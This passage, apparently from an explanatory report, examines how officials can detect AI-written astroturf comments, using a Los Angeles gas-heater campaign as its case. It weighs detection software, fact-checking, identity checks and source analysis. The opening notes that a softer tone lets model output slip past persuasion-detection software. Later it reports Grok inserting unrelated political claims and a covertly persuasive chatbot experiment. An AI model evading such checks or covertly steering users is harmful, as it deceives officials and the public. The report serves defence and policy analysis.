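A model left to write freely uses many obvious signs of persuasion, including commands to the reader. The subtle rewrites used "might" more often and favoured plain statements over exclamations and rhetorical questions. Asking for a softer tone is therefore enough to get past such software. But the experiment did not measure whether the subtle versions still changed readers' minds, so some of what the software missed may have been harmless. All four models are also well behind current ones, which might do better.

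Even perfect software of this kind would be the wrong tool for an official, because people write to officials to persuade them. It would flag the resident's letter about the pool, all 20,000 emails against the heater rules and any well-argued email supporting those rules. A filter that acted on these flags would suppress ordinary political speech. The software would also miss the clearest deception in the heater campaign, which concerned the senders' names and not their arguments.

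Checking facts is a more useful way to judge content. Takemura reports that the gas utility and its allies spread misleading information about the rules, and an agency can correct a false claim without knowing who or what wrote it. A public correction also restricts speech less than a filter does, because nobody loses the chance to comment. Checking facts is much harder in a private chat where a bot makes 37 claims in 15 minutes. Accuracy in such chats depends mainly on the company that built the model and the campaign that instructed it.

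### Checking whether the sender is a real person

Identity checks ignore the wording, so neither editing nor an unmarked model can defeat them. They differ in what they prove:

- A link that the sender has to click in a confirmation email proves that somebody controls the address, but one person can control hundreds of addresses.
- Matching names against a list of residents proves that the person exists. It would have passed the three disowned emails, since the people named on them were real.
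- Contacting the named person by a separate route, such as a phone number or postal address from public records, can show whether that person sent the message.

Checking with the named senders has already exposed problems elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the people named as senders knew nothing about the emails. CiviClick was involved in that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people whose names appeared on comments about air quality rules told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had never sent any. That campaign used a different company, Speak4.

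Checking a sample takes much less work than checking everyone. If staff in Los Angeles had phoned a random sample until 100 people answered, and 60 had disowned their emails, they could have estimated that between 50% and 70% of the emails were unauthorised, assuming that people who answered were like those who didn't. They couldn't make an estimate like this with a 3% reply rate, so most of the effort should go into reaching people.

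The agency is considering a check on every submission, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. This would prevent most forgeries but also put off some genuine commenters. Oakland Privacy points out that people may comment at local meetings in California anonymously or under an alias. A resident might need this protection to criticise her landlord or employer. A check that requires identity documents would remove that protection, and a leak would expose everyone who had commented.

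The planning researcher Nader Afzalan, quoted in Planning Magazine, suggests the gentler options of asking commenters for a postcode, asking about their stake in the issue, or confirming their identities and then letting them comment anonymously. Residents and bots can both supply a postcode easily. Confirming identities offers better protection if a separate organisation does it and passes the agency only the comments. The agency would then know, for example, that 500 letters came from 500 people without learning who they were.

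Officials also can't learn from identity checks how much each person cares. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people to produce the 20,000 emails. If so, about 4% of them responded, and some may have only approved a message someone else wrote. Cabaldon argues that public comment used to require some effort, which helped officials judge how much an issue mattered. Now anyone can use a model to send a long, personal letter with a single click.

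### Checking whether many messages share a source

Officials can also look for signs that messages came from one place, such as a shared sending address, bursts of emails minutes apart, or the same unusual mistake in different letters. This worked best in Los Angeles, where the agency's staff became suspicious after examining the emails' language patterns and technical data. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

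Before language models, officials could often recognise a campaign because every letter was the same. A model can now word each letter differently, so matching phrases is less useful. Similar arguments are also weaker evidence of a campaign than they seem, because unconnected people who ask the same chatbot for help may get much the same points. Records of where and when messages were sent avoid this problem, although a careful organiser can spread messages across many addresses and days.

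Messages that share a source were organised by someone, but they are not necessarily forged. Unions, churches and environmental groups have long given their members letters to send, and Oakland Privacy notes that advocates lawfully submit comments in the thousands or even millions. An agency that discarded every organised email would shut out people who rely on groups to tell them when a decision is due. It would be fairer for the agency to report the emails as one campaign, say how many senders it confirmed in a sample, and ask the organiser who paid for the campaign.

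AI companies can look for coordination while the text is being written. An account that requests 500 letters to the same council in 500 different names stands out, even if no single letter would. The company can investigate or close the account even if people later edit every letter. But this requires the company to examine its users' conversations, including those of people working on sensitive causes, and a charity preparing letters for 500 real members might look much the same. The company also can't monitor someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

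Account monitoring also would not help if the company itself were doing the persuading. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and people soon noticed. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could catch subtler attempts by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers over time. This would not intrude on users' privacy, because the auditors ask the questions themselves. In their experiment, users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company would also risk losing customers.

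For campaigns like the one in Los Angeles, the organiser holds the most useful records. On 18 March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the heater campaign and a similar one, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). Investigators could ask CiviClick for any records of who approved each email, when, and from which device. Those records would show whether the people named had agreed to write to the board, whether or not AI wrote the emails.
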